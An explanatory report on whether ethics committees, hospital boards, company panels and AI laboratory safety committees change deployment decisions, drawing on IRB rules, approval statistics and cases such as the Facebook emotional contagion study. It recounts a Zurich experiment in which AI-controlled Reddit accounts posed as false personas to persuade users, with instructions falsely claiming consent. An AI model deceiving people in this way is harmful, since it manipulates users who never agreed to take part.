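# Do internal ethics bodies change deployment decisions? Evidence from research, hospital and AI company committees

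## Ethics committees, review boards and the decisions they can change

An internal ethics body is a committee that reviews its own organisation's projects on ethical or safety grounds, usually before they go ahead. Universities and hospitals have had such committees for decades, and several AI companies now have them too. Some can stop a project, while others can only give an opinion, which the people in charge may ignore. Either kind can meet and write letters for years without changing any study, treatment or product. The question is whether these bodies change deployment decisions, meaning decisions to start, release, sell or continue something. In research, this is the decision to run the study.

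The comparison takes in four kinds of body.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it receives | What it can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB) | Scientists, clinicians and lay people | The written plan for a study on people, before the study starts | Yes, yes with changes, or no |
| Clinical ethics committee | Usually doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains and an ethicist or lawyer | A hard question about one patient's treatment | Usually advice only |
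| Company review panel | Usually employees, sometimes outsiders | A product, a customer or a piece of research | Whatever the company allows, from advice to a veto |
| Safety committee at an AI laboratory | Senior staff, or members of the board of directors | Test results and proposed safeguards for a model | Recommendations, and sometimes an order to wait |

In the United States, the Common Rule, a regulation on human research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal departments, governs who sits on an institutional review board (IRB). HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but not take part in the review.

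Clinical ethics committees deal with individual patients. A typical question is whether to keep a ventilator running for a woman who cannot speak for herself and whose relatives disagree. The committee hears from the people involved and advises them, but the decision normally stays with the family and the treating doctors.

Company panels have no standard form because each company writes its own rules. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define such a panel broadly as a collective body "intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Their examples include a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership and a DeepMind committee that was involved in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

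### One study, from submission to amendment

If a physiotherapy team at an English hospital wants to compare two exercise programmes for people with a new knee joint, it must first take its plan to a research ethics committee. The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees these committees in England. The steps and time limits that follow come from its 2026 guidance for studies that do not test a medicine, *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs*.

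The physiotherapists fill in an online form, attach the protocol (the written plan of the study) and the information sheet for participants, and book a place at a committee meeting. Staff check that the application is complete. If something is missing, the team has seven days from submission to supply it. The committee then has 30 days to give a first opinion. Before the meeting, a lead reviewer writes up the ethical issues for the other members. The HRA advises applicants to attend the meeting if they can.

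The first opinion can be favourable, favourable subject to conditions, provisional with a request for further information, or unfavourable. It is not usually a plain yes or no, according to the University of St Andrews' *Review outcomes*, a guide for researchers. American boards can approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it, and the rules make refusal harder than approval. A single experienced reviewer may approve certain minimal-risk studies, but only a full meeting of the board can reject one. The board must then give written reasons and let the investigator respond.

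Requests tend to be concrete. *Request for Further Information (RFI) and Ethics Review Form (ERF) recommendations* (2025), guidance for committee members in England and Wales, gives a model request in which the committee tells the team to add a study calendar because the information sheet is vague about the time commitment. One of its bad examples is "Sample size of 20-100? Needs justification", which doesn't make clear whether the number is too low or too high.

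A Health and Disability Ethics Committee in New Zealand asked a team planning a five-year study to describe its safety plan for participants who needed mental health support, according to the committee's minutes (HDEC, 2025). It also asked the team to tie mileage payments to inflation and to replace a stipend with gift cards, because a stipend is taxed and can affect the income of people on benefits. The committee then gave conditional approval, which takes effect once the team has supplied the changes or answers.

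If the English committee gives a provisional opinion and asks the physiotherapists for a study calendar, they have 60 days to answer and may not make other changes in the process. If they neither answer nor obtain an extension, the committee issues an unfavourable opinion. If they answer in full, the committee gives its final opinion within 10 days. After an unfavourable opinion, a team can revise the study and apply again, which the HRA recommends wherever possible, or appeal, in which case a different committee reviews the original application.

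The committee keeps some control over the study after approval. Six months in, the physiotherapists decide to add a blood test. British guidance called such a change an amendment until April 2026 and now calls it a modification. Under HRA's *The approvals process for non-CTIMP modifications (amendments)* (2026), the committee has 35 days to respond to a substantial modification and can give the same four answers. According to HRA's *Update to 'amendment' terminology for non-CTIMPs*, some changes that don't significantly affect participants' safety or rights go to the committee for information only. In the United States, investigators must wait for the IRB's approval before they change an approved study, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard.

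### One AI model, from testing to release

Schuett and colleagues call the deployment decision a decisive moment for AI, since the company can still look for failures and stop. Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release in September 2026, shows how a review reaches that moment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a company policy, sorts dangerous capabilities by level. If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until the risks have been sufficiently minimised. At Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

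Staff test the model to determine its risk level. OpenAI first thought Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, ran more evaluations, and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which meant stronger safeguards.

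OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends the level and type of safeguards. Executives can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), the board committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Both committees were still in place in October 2026, when *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees the company had just dismissed, addressed them as responsible for safety oversight.

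The physiotherapists in the knee study need the committee's favourable opinion before they can begin. At OpenAI, by contrast, the staff committee makes a recommendation and the executives decide, though a committee of directors can hold up the release.

Public release is also only the last of several decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for three stages: containment in closed computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale during external deployment. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company's formal risk assessment applies to covered models that it has deployed externally, but only in some cases to models in internal use. A committee that reviewed only public releases would miss anything a model did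 while staff were already working with it.

### Block, delay, reshape and deter

An ethics body can change a deployment decision in four ways. It can *block* a project that would otherwise have gone ahead, *delay* a project until a condition is met, or *reshape* a project so that it goes ahead with changes that matter for risk or rights. It can also *deter* a project, when people drop or alter it before submitting it because they expect review.

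Official verdicts match these effects only loosely. If the physiotherapists receive an unfavourable opinion, rewrite their study and get it approved on the second attempt, the committee has reshaped the study rather than blocked it. A request for information can block a study if the team gives up and never replies. The ordinary wait for a meeting does not count as a delay in this sense, because every study waits and no condition is attached.

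Reshaping is the hardest to judge because so many requests concern documents, and a count of "changes requested" treats minor corrections the same as changes that protect participants. The guidance for English and Welsh members limits them to two examples of spelling or grammar errors, and correcting those doesn't change anyone's risk. Replacing a taxed stipend with gift cards does protect a participant's income. The New Zealand safety plan may have changed only the information sheet, or it may have changed the study. If the team already had a plan but had left it out of the sheet, participants learned something they had a right to know. If the team wrote the plan because the committee asked, the study itself became safer.

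Deterrence leaves no record in the committee's files. A surgeon may drop the idea of a sham operation because "ethics would never pass it", or an engineer may add a filter to a model the week before the safety committee sees it. People also abandon harmless and useful projects to avoid the paperwork, so deterrence is not always a gain.

### What would have happened anyway

A change counts as the committee's work only if it would not have happened without the committee. If the hospital's research office would have insisted on a study calendar anyway, the committee's request made no difference to the participants.

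A committee's decision letters can overstate or understate its effect. In a hypothetical example, a committee reviews 100 studies and requires important changes in 60, but in 25 of those the team or its funder would have made the same changes anyway. In 10 of the other 40 studies, the team had already changed its plans before submitting because it expected objections. The committee therefore changed 35 + 10 = 45 studies, although its letters record changes to 60. If fewer of the required changes would have happened anyway and more teams had changed their plans before submitting, the letters could understate the committee's effect.

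The 25 and the 10 are the figures that nobody can find in a file. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains why this is so for IRBs. The board is one part of a larger system of protection, and its contribution is hard to separate from those of the sponsor, the institution, the investigator and the research staff. The same is true at an AI company, where security engineers, lawyers, large customers and governments may all press for the safeguard that the safety committee recommends.

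A committee can catch problems and still leave the organisation worse off. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. For example, the board might catch five problems when the engineers would have caught six had they felt responsible.

The cleanest way to test whether review changes decisions would be to assign projects at random either to be reviewed or to proceed without review. The law rules this out for much research on people, because American institutions may not begin a federally supported study covered by the Common Rule until an institutional review board (IRB) has approved it. Studies exempt from review make a poor comparison group, since many are exempt because they are low in risk. Researchers can compare the submitted plan with the approved one, but this misses projects that investigators changed or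 dropped before submission because they expected objections. They can also ask investigators what they would have done without review, though the answers depend on memory and candour.

### Why most of the evidence comes from research committees

Research ethics committees are the best-studied of the four bodies, partly because they are easy to count. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) puts the number of institutional review boards (IRBs) under federal oversight in the United States at about 2,300. They issue written verdicts in standard categories and must by regulation keep records. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) gathered 198 empirical articles on research ethics review published between 1979 and 2014, 79 of which used administrative data. None was a controlled trial of review procedures, and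 the field had no agreed measure of whether review works. In 2023, GAO still found no validated measure of how well IRBs protect people.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company board could act as an IRB that considers safety in general, not only the safety of research participants. The analogy is useful but limited, because the law backs a research committee, whereas an AI laboratory's safety committee has mostly the powers the company chose to give it.

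A research committee also judges a fixed protocol, which states who will take part and what will happen to them. The team must return to the committee before making any significant change. An AI model keeps changing as its developers train it further and connect it to new tools, and they discover some of its abilities only by testing. The nearest thing to a protocol for a model is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and said that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of those industries.

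The people at risk also differ. A study mainly endangers those who enrol in it, so an IRB checks that researchers minimise the risks, that participants know enough to consent, and that they are selected fairly. Of these checks, only the one on minimising risk applies easily to a model like Astra. If someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients whose records leak were never enrolled and could not have been asked for consent.

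## When review is required and whether its decision binds

A research ethics committee has power over a study only if a law, a funder or an institution gives it that power. In the United States, Congress tied review to federal research funding in the National Research Act of 1974, which it passed two years after a news report revealed that the Public Health Service had withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in a study at Tuskegee. According to GAO, the act required organisations that applied to HHS for grants or contracts for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up an IRB.

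The Common Rule still covers only research on people that HHS or another participating department conducts or supports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for research on the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices, which apply regardless of who funds the research. A drug company's trial therefore needs a board's approval even if it is entirely privately funded. A privately funded study of a new surgical technique may not need approval, and GAO gives this as an example of research outside the federal requirements.

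Where the Common Rule applies, university officials may not overrule an IRB's refusal to approve a study, though they may turn down a study it has approved. An IRB can also suspend or end a study that departs from the IRB's requirements or has caused unexpected serious harm. It must report its reasons to the investigator, the institution and the federal department.

The federal government can suspend research at an institution that fails to protect participants. In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people.

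### What American boards do not have to review

Some federally funded work does not need review by a board. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a clinic that surveys its patients only to shorten its own waiting times usually falls outside the rule. The rule also exempts several kinds of low-risk research, including many surveys and interviews, studies of ordinary classroom teaching and some work with existing records.

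One exemption covers brief, harmless tasks, such as solving puzzles in a noisy room, for adults who agree in advance. If researchers deceive participants about the purpose of the task, the exemption applies only if participants have agreed beforehand that they may be misled. The rule doesn't specify who decides whether a study is exempt, but federal guidance recommends that investigators not decide this for themselves.

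In expedited review, a single member can approve a study that poses minimal risk and falls into a category the government lists, such as taking small blood samples or collecting saliva. Minor changes to approved studies also qualify for expedited review.

A board can also waive informed consent if it finds, among other things, that the risk is minimal, the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform participants afterwards. A secret experiment on social media may therefore be allowed, but only if someone outside the research team agrees to the secrecy.

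The largest gap in required review is privately funded company research. If a social media company changes what its users see to study their moods, federal rules do not require review unless the study involves federal money or an FDA-regulated product. Maryland, however, applies the Common Rule to all research on people in the state, whoever pays, and many universities choose to review all their own studies.

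AI research often falls into this gap. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to search papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, for studies that collected original data from people. About 9% of the papers did so, and about 26% of those reported independent ethics review. The share was 54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI. Authors may have left out reviews that took place, so these figures measure reporting rather than review. Who counts as a participant is also disputed. In its checklist for authors, the Association for Computational Linguistics, for example, treats the crowdworkers who label training data as distinct from human subjects.

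### A different boundary in Switzerland

In Switzerland, whether research needs ethical approval depends on its subject rather than its funding. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) explains that, under the Human Research Act, a cantonal ethics commission must approve research on human diseases or on the structure and functioning of the body before it begins. The law requires no such approval for other research on people, even if the researchers deceive them or film them with a hidden camera.

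Whether a study needs cantonal approval generally depends on its aim rather than its method. For example, a brain-imaging study of people making a purchase needs approval if it investigates how a region of the brain works, but a study that tracks shoppers' eyes to see how alert they are does not.

The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences cannot say definitively whether a considerable part of the faculty's research requires ethics review, according to its guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025).

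| Study | United States, federal rules | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests a new drug with its own money | Approval required | Approval required |
| A private foundation pays surgeons to test a new operation | Generally not required | Approval required |
| Psychologists with a government grant secretly experiment on members of an online forum | Approval required | Not required by law |
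| A company studies the moods of its healthy users with its own money | Not required | Generally not required by law |

The next two cases come from the last two rows.

### The Facebook emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. They wanted to know whether emotions spread between people without face-to-face contact.

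Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a drop of about 0.1%, and slightly more negative ones. The reverse happened to people who saw fewer negative posts. The users did not know they were in an experiment, but the paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent.

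Cornell's IRB had not approved the experiment, though many readers assumed it had. In a statement on 30 June 2014, Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never individual users' data. The board had therefore concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on people and that the university did not need to review the study. According to the *Washington Post*, Facebook had run the experiment before anyone consulted the board.

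So Cornell's board ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether the experiment was acceptable. It also could not have changed what happened to users that January, because the week-long experiment was already over. The journal later published an expression of concern. Its editors noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company's methods had not fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

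The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time that an IRB could properly have approved the study with a waiver of consent, because the risk was low and telling people in advance would have spoiled the result. If Meyer is right, review would most likely have led Facebook to notify users afterwards. That would still have mattered, because users would have learned about the experiment from Facebook rather than from the news two years later.

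### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the Zurich case, a committee did see the plan in advance. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI-controlled accounts posted 1,783 comments there over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers counted how often the person who had started a discussion awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a comment that has changed someone's view.

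Some accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate AI system guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories to make the comments more persuasive. That system's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

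The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the wider project in 2024. The Reddit experiment was one of its four studies, a university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), a reporter at the *Washington Post*. In the account that the university gave 404 Media, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and gave three pieces of advice:

- justify the chosen approach better
- inform participants as much as possible
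- comply fully with the platform's rules

The university described this advice as "recommendations that are not legally binding" and said that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project.

The researchers did not follow the advice on the platform's rules. In a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and apologised. They argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

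By the researchers' own explanation, a study built on undisclosed AI comments could not comply with a ban on AI comments. If that advice had been binding, they would have had to get the moderators' permission, move the experiment elsewhere or abandon it. The advice was not binding, and the experiment went ahead.

The Zurich committee's rules of procedure, *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), provide for review at the project leader's request. The committee can give a positive, conditionally positive or negative opinion, but the rules give it no power to inspect or stop a study. Funders and journals often ask for ethics approval, however, so withholding a positive opinion can make a study hard to fund or publish. If the committee had made compliance with Reddit's rules a condition, it could not have prevented the posts, but it could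 have left the researchers without the approval that a journal would ask to see.

In a post preserved by the AI Incident Database, the forum's moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without first consulting it. The committee's rules may not have required them to consult it. Under those rules, researchers should apply again if a change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a checklist question they had answered "no" before. If they had already answered "yes" to the questions about deception and missing consent, more intrusive deception might not have altered any answer.

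The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers themselves and made it public in April 2025. After a complaint, the lead researcher received a formal warning. In a reply quoted by the moderators, the committee said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Within days, however, the researchers decided not to publish, after a public outcry and Reddit's threat of legal action. Public pressure had more effect than the committee's advice, but it came after the users had been deceived.

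### What Zurich changed

The university told 404 Media that the committee intended to adopt a stricter review process and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the form researchers fill in to decide whether they need review, now reflects some of this. It includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community. According to its notes, respecting those norms often means working with the community's representatives.

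That question is missing from the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), which appears to be an earlier version of the same form. In 2022, though, researchers who answered "yes" to any of the main questions had to apply to the committee. In 2026 an application is only "recommended". The notes also allow researchers to depart from a community's rules if they weigh the ethical implications carefully and justify them, whereas the committee had advised the Reddit team to comply fully.

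The new question makes a platform's rules harder to overlook, and a future team may change its plans because of it. But the committee has gained no legal power. *Research involving Human Beings*, the University of Zurich's page for researchers, still describes ethics review outside the Human Research Act as not legally required.

### What happens after approval

Even a binding decision changes a study only if the researchers carry it out. American boards must review riskier ongoing studies at least once a year, but most minimal-risk studies have not needed annual review since the Common Rule's latest revision took effect. The annual review depends largely on what researchers report about their own work, though a board may also send someone to observe how they obtain consent.

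Few studies have checked what researchers actually do. Smith, Moore and Tunstall-Pedoe (*BMJ*, 1997) followed up 30 approved projects in Tayside, Scotland, by visiting the researchers and checking consent forms and patients' notes. Researchers on one project had obtained only oral consent, and in a quarter of the projects at least one consent form was filled in incorrectly. This is direct evidence of how projects were run, but it comes from a single committee nearly thirty years ago, and an incorrectly completed form doesn't always mean the patient hadn't agreed.

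A larger study, published in *JAMA* in 2004 by An-Wen Chan and colleagues, found more frequent departures of another kind. They compared 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved with the resulting articles. In 62% of the trials, the articles had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main result that a trial sets out to measure. Such changes can mislead doctors who rely on the results, but they are weak evidence about whether the researchers exposed participants to risks that the committees had not accepted.

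Studies of animal ethics committees, which also approve experiments, do little to fill the gap. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, found 19 empirical studies, only one of which looked at whether researchers complied with committees' decisions. That study used interviews and a questionnaire, and led one organisation to improve its software for submitting experiments. Varga concluded that little was known about how much committees' decisions affect everyday scientific work.

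These findings mean that an approved protocol is weak evidence of what happened in the study, though they don't give a reliable rate of departures that endanger participants. Approval by a company's review panel is also weak evidence of what was done, because a team can change a project after the panel has seen it.

### Committees that companies set up for research on people

Some technology companies have created their own versions of an IRB for research that no law requires them to review. Facebook announced a new internal review process in October 2014, after the emotional contagion study became public. In 2016, two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process in *Evolving the IRB*. Staff with expertise in fields such as law, ethics and policy examined proposals that needed closer attention.

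Microsoft Research has had an IRB registered with HHS. Google DeepMind has had a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which reviews experiments in which people interact with AI systems or with each other. Papers published as late as 2024 report approval from these committees, so both were reviewing studies in the years before then. These reports don't show whether either committee is still meeting in December 2026, since a paper often appears long after its review. They also give no information about studies that a committee refused or changed.

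Registering with the government doesn't bring all of a company's research under federal rules. If the work is privately funded and involves no FDA-regulated product, the company decides what its committee reviews and whether a refusal is final, and it can close the committee. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that commercial interests may conflict with participants' interests, and that participants who have signed a confidentiality agreement may be afraid to report a problem.

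Many journals ask authors about ethics review, which puts some outside pressure on companies, but only if they publish. Meyer warned in 2014 that harsh criticism of the Facebook study could lead companies to keep testing how their products affect people's moods, but call it product development and keep the results to themselves.

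## How often research ethics committees reject or change studies

Research ethics committees reject few of the studies they review and ask for changes to many more. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the United Kingdom in 2015, committees rejected 5% of the applications that came to a full meeting, approved 5% as submitted, and approved 19% on condition of minor changes. The other 71% received a provisional opinion, so the research team had to answer questions or revise its application before the committee would decide. Of these provisional opinions, 99.9% eventually became favourable.

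More recent figures are similar. In England in 2023–24, 70% of the studies that did not test a medicine received a provisional opinion at a full meeting, according to the Health Research Authority. First opinions on drug trials don't indicate their quality, because committees could only give a provisional one while the medicines regulator made its own decision. In their final opinions, committees approved 574 of 608 drug trials (94%) and rejected 27 (4%). The Health Research Authority's *Performance report* (2026) gives the same rejection rate for drug trials in 2025–26.

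Rejections are sometimes overturned on appeal. Seven teams in England appealed in 2023–24. A second committee approved four of the studies and rejected one, and the other two teams were advised to submit new applications.

### Counts from five countries

Low rejection rates are common elsewhere too, but committees differ widely in how often they ask for changes. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research* (Decullier, Lhéritier and Chapuis, 2005) covers a year of files at 25 of France's 48 committees. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* (Benfatto and Drago, 2021) counts the opinions of one committee in Sicily. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014) does the same for the Faculty of Tropical Medicine at Mahidol University in Thailand, which has one panel for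 clinical studies and another for the rest. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* (Kudaibergenova and Jain, 2026) covers five years of letters from a committee that specialises in public health. *Never mind the scientific quality, feel the ethics?* (Angell, Bryman and colleagues) gives older national figures for the United Kingdom.

| Place and period | What the figures cover | Approved as submitted | Changes or information requested | Rejected |
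|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1994 (Decullier and colleagues) | 976 approved protocols | 31% | 69% | Left out of the sample |
| United Kingdom, October 2005 to March 2006 (Angell and colleagues) | All applications, including withdrawn ones | About 15% | About 64% | About 8% |
| Mahidol University, January 2010 to September 2013 (Adams and colleagues) | 278 new studies | 17% | 83% | 2% of clinical studies, 1% of others |
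| Sicily, June 2014 to December 2018 (Benfatto and Drago) | 822 opinions | 448 (54.5%) | 374 (45.5%) | 20 (2.4%) |
| United Kingdom, 2015 (Dixon-Woods and colleagues) | Applications to full meetings | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2018 to 2022 (Kudaibergenova and Jain) | 138 applications | 76 (55%) | 62 (45%) | 0 |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The French sample contains only approved protocols, so it has no rejection rate. Decullier and colleagues list the protocols they left out, including 16 that were rejected and 48 that were withdrawn. Adding these back gives a rejection rate of about 1.5%. In Sicily, the 20 rejected protocols must be among the 374 in the column for changes, since the other 448 were approved without changes.

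One committee's rate can also change a lot in a few years. The Sicilian committee asked for revisions in 21% of its opinions in 2014 and 57% in 2018, so how strict it appears depends on the year studied.

### Studies that end without a rejection

Researchers withdraw more studies than committees reject. In France, withdrawn protocols outnumbered rejected ones by three to one. In Britain in 2005–06, researchers withdrew about 10% of applications before committee review and another 3% after a provisional opinion, while committees rejected about 8%.

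Withdrawals can have little to do with ethics. At Mahidol, investigators withdrew six studies because of money, a change of site or other problems within the team. The committee closed another eight after waiting more than six months for a reply. Its questions may have blocked some of those eight, while other teams may have run out of funds. The Kyrgyz committee required three teams to improve their study design and return for a second full review. One never returned, but the committee recorded no rejections.

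### What committees ask researchers to change

Dixon-Woods and colleagues coded the minutes and letters for 210 applications to five English committees in 2012 and 2013. The committees asked for revisions in 97 of 110 applications in the first year and 92 of 100 in the second, or nine in ten overall. They made 1,325 requests in all, about six per application.

Of these requests, 63% concerned documents such as consent forms and information sheets, and 31% asked for further information. Only 6% asked the researchers to change the protocol, the design or a procedure, such as how they would recruit people or obtain consent. About one application in four (53) received at least one request for a change of this kind.

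That is only a rough measure of how often review substantially changed a study, because some protocol changes are trivial and changes to documents can matter to participants.

The committees raised concerns about design, conduct or recruitment in 192 of the 210 applications, but they asked for changes in these areas far less often. Researchers may have settled many of the concerns with an explanation, which gives the committee better grounds for approving the study without changing it.

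When French committees required major revisions, 46% of the 1,438 points they raised concerned patient information and consent, and 23% concerned eligibility, sample size, objectives and the scientific basis of the study. In Sicily, the main reason for revision was a legal or administrative problem in 30% of the revised protocols, consent and patient information in 28%, privacy in 14%, and sample size, eligibility, treatment or another protocol matter in 21%. Benfatto and Drago say that the legal problems were mostly faults in insurance documents, such as a certificate with the wrong dates, and raised no ethical concern.

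The Kyrgyz committee asked for better handling of data in 27 of the 59 applications it approved provisionally. Its requests on the other 32 were evenly divided between study design and the protection of participants.

Review looks much more thorough in the Thai figures. The Mahidol panels raised eligibility in 62% of new studies, and the balance of risk and benefit in 57% of clinical ones. Part of the difference arises because Adams and colleagues recorded every issue raised in a study, whereas Benfatto and Drago recorded one main reason for each revised protocol. A protocol with ten comments on its consent form and one on eligibility would count towards the Thai figure for eligibility, but probably not the Sicilian one.

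Varga describes Swedish research on the minutes of animal ethics committees from 1989 to 2000, which found that the committees approved 18.1% of applications only after changes. Most of the changes were what animal researchers call refinement, meaning a modified procedure that causes the animals less pain or distress. These committees, which have no consent forms to correct, asked for changes less often than the British committees did, but their requests were usually about reducing harm.

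### Do more requests mean more problems?

The number of requests depends partly on a committee's habits. In 2013 the Health Research Authority assigned an ethics officer to six English committees. The officer read each application before the meeting, discussed problems with the applicants and could tell the committee which corrections the applicants had already agreed to make. The aim was for committees to approve more studies at the first attempt.

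The intervention tested in the trial didn't work. The six committees gave provisional opinions to 57% of applications both before and during the trial. In 18 comparison committees, the share rose from 63% to 69%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The number of requests per application also stayed at about six.

This was a weak test, because in 31 of the 100 applications with full records the officer and the applicant never spoke before the meeting. Applicants also could not submit corrected documents in advance. Still, Dixon-Woods and colleagues found committees giving provisional opinions on applications whose faults would have allowed approval with conditions. One committee withheld approval because an information sheet needed "a less Americanised format" and the consent form lacked a standard clause. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting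 that committees may see a list of faults as proof of their own diligence.

Answering a committee's requests takes time, whether or not they improve the study. In France the median time to approval was 16 days for a protocol that needed no changes, 27 days with minor changes and 48 days with major ones. About 19% of protocols needed at least two rounds of major revision. Among those that needed three or more, questions about methods and statistics became more prominent than before relative to legal and administrative points, probably because paperwork is quick to fix.

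At Mahidol, 70% of studies with comments on risk and benefit took more than 60 days to approve, compared with 38% of the others. Investigators caused much of the delay by replying slowly, and riskier studies might have taken longer in any case.

### How committees judge the science

A badly designed study can expose people to risk and discomfort without producing useful knowledge, so its design is also an ethical matter. In the mid-2000s, British guidance told committees to check that someone else had adequately reviewed a study's science rather than review it themselves, but committees went further. Angell and colleagues read 141 letters in which British committees had rejected an application or given it a provisional opinion, and 104 of them (74%) raised scientific issues. The most common issue was the sample, such as who would be included and whether there would be enough people.

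These issues came up in 47 of the 49 applications that committees eventually rejected, and in 51 of the 85 that they approved after a provisional opinion. One committee rejected a trial of a cream because patients given a placebo would go without a proven treatment "for an investigation with no clear purpose". The difference in rates suggests that scientific quality influenced decisions, but doesn't prove it, because a committee that has decided to reject a study for another reason may list every fault it can find.

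The Sicilian committee twice rejected a trial of a drug for children with multiple sclerosis because some of them would receive only a placebo. No drug was licensed for these children, but doctors routinely gave them one approved for other uses. The committee recommended testing the new drug against that treatment instead. But its refusal could keep children out of the placebo group only at the sites under its authority.

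In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) asked whether IRBs in the United States give their members and applicants written guidance on scientific merit. They collected manuals, checklists and protocol templates from 35 non-profit institutions, most chosen for their many submissions to an FDA database. They searched these documents for keywords linked to 15 aspects of a good trial.

Nearly all the institutions mentioned a study's design and risks. Only 63% used any of the keywords for randomisation (assigning people to treatments by chance). About 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias, such as keeping patients and doctors unaware of who receives which treatment. Only 10% mentioned confounders, which are other differences between groups that can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

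A keyword search is a generous test, because a manual that contains the word "placebo" passes even if it has no advice on when a placebo is acceptable. The gaps in the written guidance are therefore real. They are weaker evidence about what happens in meetings, where a statistician may raise confounding without a manual. Shum and colleagues cite interviews in which some board members said they ignored scientific merit or felt unqualified to judge it, so at least some boards have the problem in practice.

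### Documents before and after review

A decision letter records what a committee asked for. Comparing the documents before and after review comes closer to what changed.

For large American cancer trials, research networks sponsored by the National Cancer Institute wrote a consent form, and local IRBs then adapted it for their own hospitals. *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (2013) reports that the forms seemed to become longer and less readable. If so, local review made them less useful for their main purpose, helping patients decide whether to take part. The IRBs may not be solely responsible, since a hospital's lawyers can also add standard paragraphs.

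Consent documents are among the things committees most often ask researchers to change. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that people rarely formally assess how well a consent form works for participants. A committee can therefore request hundreds of changes over the years without learning whether they improve participants' understanding.

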